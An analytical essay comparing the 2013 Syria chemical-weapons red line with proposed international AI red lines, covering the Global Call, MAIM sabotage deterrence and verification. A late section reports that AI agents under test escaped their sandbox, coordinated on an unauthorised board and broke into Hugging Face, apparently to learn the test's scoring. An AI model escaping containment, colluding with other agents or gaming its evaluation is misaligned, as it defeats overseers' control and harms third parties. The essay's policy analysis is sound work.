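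*Syria and the Problems of Compellence*, an August 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes the planned strike as a few days of cruise missiles that were not meant to change the balance of the war. Rhodes calls it wishful thinking to suppose that such a strike would have removed Assad or prevented the refugee crisis. DePetris, in *Reassessing Obama's Syria red line ten years later* (2023), also thinks the war would have continued after a strike, which might not have affected Assad's thinking at all.

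President Donald Trump's strikes offer some evidence. On 7 April 2017, after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, American ships fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base. Syrian aircraft were soon flying from it again. Investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqeb in February 2018, and the Douma attack came two months later. On 14 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites that they linked to the chemical weapons programme. No attack as deadly as Douma followed, although the United States accused Syria of using chlorine again in May 2019.

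The first strike may have discouraged the use of sarin, but it did not end chemical attacks. The second looks more successful, but the rebels in Douma had agreed to leave one day after the gas attack, and the government was winning the war. The government therefore soon had less reason to use chemical weapons, whatever the United States did.

We can infer little from either of Trump's strikes about what a strike in 2013 would have done. In 2013 Assad had his full arsenal, his position was weaker, and American planners had no Russian air force in Syria to avoid. The 2013 operation would also have lasted days rather than one night. It might have frightened him more than Trump's strikes did, or made him desperate enough to use more sarin. Either way, he would have kept his stockpile unless a deal had also followed the strike.

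### A line drawn before the decision

Some critics saw the mistake before Ghouta, without the benefit of hindsight. In *Red-Line Follies*, published that May, Rothkopf (2013) compared Obama to a parent who counts to three without knowing what to do at three. He wrote that this can work on a child, but not usually on a proven mass murderer. Brookings' *Mr. Obama, Don’t Draw That Line*, from the same weeks, accepts that public lines can deter atrocities and reassure allies, but warns against drawing them carelessly with no intention of enforcing them.

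Rhodes's account supports part of this. In an earlier scripted speech, Obama had been deliberately ambiguous, saying only that Assad would be held accountable. He used the words "red line" later, at the press briefing. Rhodes thinks the August 2011 call for Assad to go may have been the worse error, because the administration had no strategy for removing him. Yacoubian (2017), in a study for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, treats both the red line and the call for Assad to go as turning points in American policy, along with decisions on arming rebels, fighting Islamic State and no-fly zones.

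A more exact threat would not necessarily have worked better. If Obama had promised a few days of missile strikes, Assad could have decided that using chemical weapons was worth enduring them. If Obama had set a minimum number of deaths for a response, he would have encouraged attacks that killed slightly fewer people. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo advise presidents to leave themselves a way out when their commitment is uncertain.

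A government can keep its threat vague in public and still decide in private what it will do and find out whether its legislature and allies will go along. The Obama administration had a year to do this, but was still working it out in the last days of August 2013. The criticism that it failed to prepare holds up best, since it does not depend on what Putin thought or on what a strike would have achieved.

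### Trump's warnings to Iran

In 2026 commentators used the episode to judge Trump. On 2 January he warned that the United States was "locked and loaded" and would come to the rescue if Iran killed peaceful protesters. He later told Iranians to keep protesting because help was on its way. That month Hammer wrote in *Is a red line still a red line?* that Trump risked repeating Obama's mistake, citing rough estimates that the death toll had risen in two weeks from 500 or 600 to possibly more than 20,000.

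In his March column, *Trump’s red lines mean nothing now*, Zakaria made the same charge against Obama's critics that they had once made against him. He recalled that Trump called Obama's handling of Syria "a disaster" and that Marco Rubio, then a senator, spoke of "generational and reputational damage".

Both columnists treat 2013 as the standard example of a president who failed to act on a threat. Hammer mentions the disarmament deal only as part of the failure. The comparison with Iran is also incomplete, because the killing there escalated after Trump's first warning, before anyone could know whether he would act. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran later in 2026, after the protesters had died, which showed that Trump was willing to use force but came too late to save them.

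## Which of Syria's problems do AI red lines share?

AI red lines share most of Syria's problems. Their wording is vague, many violations would be hard to detect, and the governments best placed to enforce them have reasons not to. They also raise problems that Syria did not, because private companies build advanced AI and its abilities grow gradually.

### What the Global Call asks for

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The limits would cover AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the campaign. It had more than 200 prominent supporters at its launch (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates,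 and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025) and now has more than 300. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The Call itself specifies no red lines. Its website gives examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, and on AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. The campaign endorses none of these in particular and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Obama, by contrast, named the forbidden act but left the response open.

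Former OPCW head Ahmet Üzümcü, in his published comment for the Call, cites a "vital common interest" in preventing irreversible harm from AI and does not mention Syria. The campaign cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent because inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That is an achievement, but the figure covers only what states declared, and Syria left a good deal out of its declaration.

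Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. The closest they have come is a statement of 22 September 2026 by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the statement calls for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed it. A week later, AI executives met at the White House and signed an accord to police themselves, which *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (Euronews, 2026) describes as "morally binding".

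Britain, France, Japan and six other governments signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, along with nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to having ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. It bans nothing and sets no thresholds or penalties, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

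Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A framework finished on that schedule would come almost a year after the Call's deadline. The campaign's own goal for 2026 was more modest, a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement that would open negotiations. The September statement is a step in that direction, but it does not start treaty talks.

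### Seven conditions for deterrence

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis listed seven conditions for successful deterrence. He wanted to test a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, suggested that the United States and China could deter each other from building dangerously powerful AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

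Abecassis illustrated his conditions with Taiwan, not Syria, and he was assessing threats between states, not a treaty. But a treaty with penalties needs to meet much the same conditions. The answers below, for Syria and for AI prohibitions of the kind the Call wants, go beyond his essay:

| Condition | Syria | AI red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do the harm without crossing the line | Partly met: a large chemical attack crossed it, but small ones might not | Doubtful: abilities grow in small steps |
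| Others can detect a crossing | Met for most attacks, not for hidden weapons | Easier for released models than for those a company keeps to itself |
| The line is clear | Not met: "a whole bunch" | Not yet met: governments have not chosen the lines |
| The enforcer has the means | Partly met: missiles could punish Assad but not safely destroy his chemicals | Met at home, through the law; doubtful abroad |
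| The enforcer has the will | In doubt | In doubt |
| The cost outweighs the gain | Not met while Assad feared losing the war | Unknown: nobody has set the penalties |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Met: Assad gave up his declared arsenal under threat | Probably met for companies and governments |

Small steps are a problem because no single step has to look like a violation, which Abecassis calls "salami slicing". Hendrycks had suggested drawing a line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human help. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could act, since the systems might then improve too fast for a rival to respond. But drawing the line earlier, by limiting one ability, would restrict a lot of ordinary work, because a model that programs better will probably also be better at AI research.

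Hendrycks and Khoja answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at months to years. That would leave time to intervene, but only if other states knew the research had started.

AI most resembles Syria's hidden stockpile in how hard it is to detect violations. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centres behind leading models are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. But an outsider can't work out what the models inside can do just from knowing where a data centre is. Abecassis notes that the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, yet without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

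The United States escaped this circle in Syria because the Ghouta attack was visible to everyone. It threatened Syria over the attack and used that threat to get inspectors into sites that outsiders could not see. A serious AI incident might give governments similar leverage, but only after the damage was done.

Abecassis would rather move the line to things that are easier to monitor, such as the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. His approach resembles what inspectors did well in Syria, where they counted chemicals and disabled equipment at known sites. Martin and Kelly (2026) are also optimistic about verification. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that independent auditors could check whether companies follow constraints on how they develop and deploy leading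 models.

An AI treaty could also shift the burden of proof. In 2013 the United States had to show that Syria had crossed the line, and any doubt helped Syria. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer that supports the campaign, argues that developers should have to prove before release that their systems will stay within the limits, as the operator of a nuclear plant must, so doubt would count against the developer. The explainer acknowledges that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot supply such proof. A strict rule could therefore keep most leading models off the market, which makes it much harder for governments to accept.

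Existing law gives negotiators little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union. Of the 127 prohibitions it found, 90 were on how people use AI and only 24 on what a system is able to do. None set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Fifty-six percent did not say who would notice a violation, and absolute bans left this out more often than conditional ones. The study leaves out the United States and China, but those two countries have been the least willing to sign anything.

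How a government can enforce a red line depends on where the developer is. Fining a company on its own territory or ordering it to stop is far easier than firing missiles at Syria. Against a foreign project, Abecassis expects sabotage to do little more than delay the work, because developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. He cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, which probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even if deterrence doesn't stop a rival completely, it can still be useful by slowing the work and pushing it towards safer methods.

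A government that expects superintelligence to determine who dominates the world might risk even more than Assad did, particularly if it thinks a rival is close behind. Abecassis adds that states are often risk-averse and that uncertainty could make them more cautious or more reckless. There is little evidence about which is more likely.

### How exact does a line have to be?

Some critics say that the Call's examples are not thresholds. One would ban deploying AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction. But textbooks and current models also help a little, so the ban is unclear until somebody says how much help is too much. The organisers respond that negotiations should settle the wording, and that choosing particular lines at the start would have lost them signatures. They add that a threshold can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary, like the maximum accident risk that regulators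 accept for a nuclear plant.

The critics are right about the text, although the organisers may have judged the tactics correctly. The explainer sensibly proposes that negotiators agree on some behaviour that is clearly acceptable and some that is clearly not, then use cases to narrow the grey area between them. According to the explainer, this should be easier for unauthorised self-copying than for power-seeking, because copying is an identifiable act.

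Hendrycks and Khoja question whether deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival seems to want to test the limit. Laws also rely on imprecise words like "reasonable". A threshold like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague, Hendrycks and Khoja admit, but states can start with a rough line and clarify it by talking to each other or, if that fails, through limited sabotage.

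Syria fits this view poorly, because Obama's line was ambiguous and the Syrian government tested it with small attacks that drew a weak response. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that Washington never clarified the line. Their argument also suits threats better than prohibitions. A president can leave an enemy unsure what will trigger a strike, but inspectors have to know what to look for, and companies have to know what they may build.

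A related worry is that each ignored red line weakens the next. Some AI safety researchers think this has already happened. Early proposals treated letting AI act independently online as a clear danger, but companies now sell that as a product. These researchers fear that even a deadly attack carried out with AI's help would be seen as one more crossed line. They would draw new lines only where somebody is ready to enforce them. Others argue that a rule can still be useful when people break it, as the law against murder is, and that giving up on red lines would solve nothing.

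In the spring of 2013 Brookings wrote that the administration's ultimatum "now seems like cheap talk". The American threat lost force when small attacks went unpunished. The ban on chemical weapons held up better. Although Syria broke it repeatedly, the ban still gave the OPCW a legal basis to inspect the country and eventually suspend its voting rights. Violations therefore seem to do more damage to a threat, which depends on one government's word, than to a prohibition that an institution keeps applying.

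AI researchers are divided over red lines too. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, all who had agreed out of 182 invited, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about whether red lines were a good response to it, but almost all favoured transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report their progress.

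Even supporters of red lines saw difficulties. One participant said that the more concrete a line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. For instance, a benchmark score is easy to check but may not show whether a model is dangerous. Another participant called verification "a nightmare". Others worried that a line set early would block useful work and that one set late would be useless. Transparency would also be hard to verify. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems that are best at coding and research out of public view.

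The sample was small and not random, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions from the transcripts. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should "trigger a big response" when crossed. That definition is closer to a tripwire than to the Call's idea of a prohibition, so the results are weaker evidence of support for a ban than they might seem.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

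In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

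In its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI had promised in advance to halt further development at a "critical" level of hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The Global Call's website also suggested banning the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure.

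It isn't clear that the break-in crossed either line. One intrusion does not prove that a model can defeat many well-defended systems. OpenAI had not released the agents, and Hugging Face is important to AI developers but not obviously critical infrastructure. As with the small sarin attacks of early 2013, something plainly unacceptable happened, but the wording left room to argue about whether it crossed a line.

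OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In August it paused some of its training for two weeks and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error. That was more than many sceptics expected. But OpenAI, which had broken its own containment, also decided the penalty, choosing what to pause and for how long.

Governments took longer to respond. The 21-country statement in September referred to AI systems that had escaped safety tests and gained access to real systems. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, a claim that does not depend on any agreed AI red line. The incident led to a corporate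 pause, a diplomatic statement and a lawsuit, but nobody had announced beforehand that the statement or the lawsuit would be a consequence.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Obama threatened a government that could decide whether to use sarin, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have ordered the attack on Hugging Face. Penalties can still make a company more careful, but they cannot deter an accident the way they might deter an order. They also have to apply to private developers, and Abecassis fears that governments, afraid of losing the race, will let their own companies press ahead. Unlike Assad, though, a company is subject to courts and regulators every day.

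Sarin has almost no peaceful use, so Syria could hand over the ingredients for it without losing anything else it needed. AI is more like chlorine, which Syria kept for civilian uses, but chlorine is a simpler case because it does not become more dangerous each year and making it safer to handle does not require predicting new abilities. The same general improvement in a model can help a programmer, a drug researcher and a hacker, and its developer may discover some of those uses only after release.

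The United States was also not competing with Syria to make sarin, so it lost nothing when Syria disarmed. The countries most able to enforce a limit on AI are the United States and China, which are home to the leading developers and are each other's main rivals. Each could suspect the other wanted a red line to catch up or stay ahead. Each could also protect its own companies from outside inspectors, much as Russia used its veto to protect Assad.
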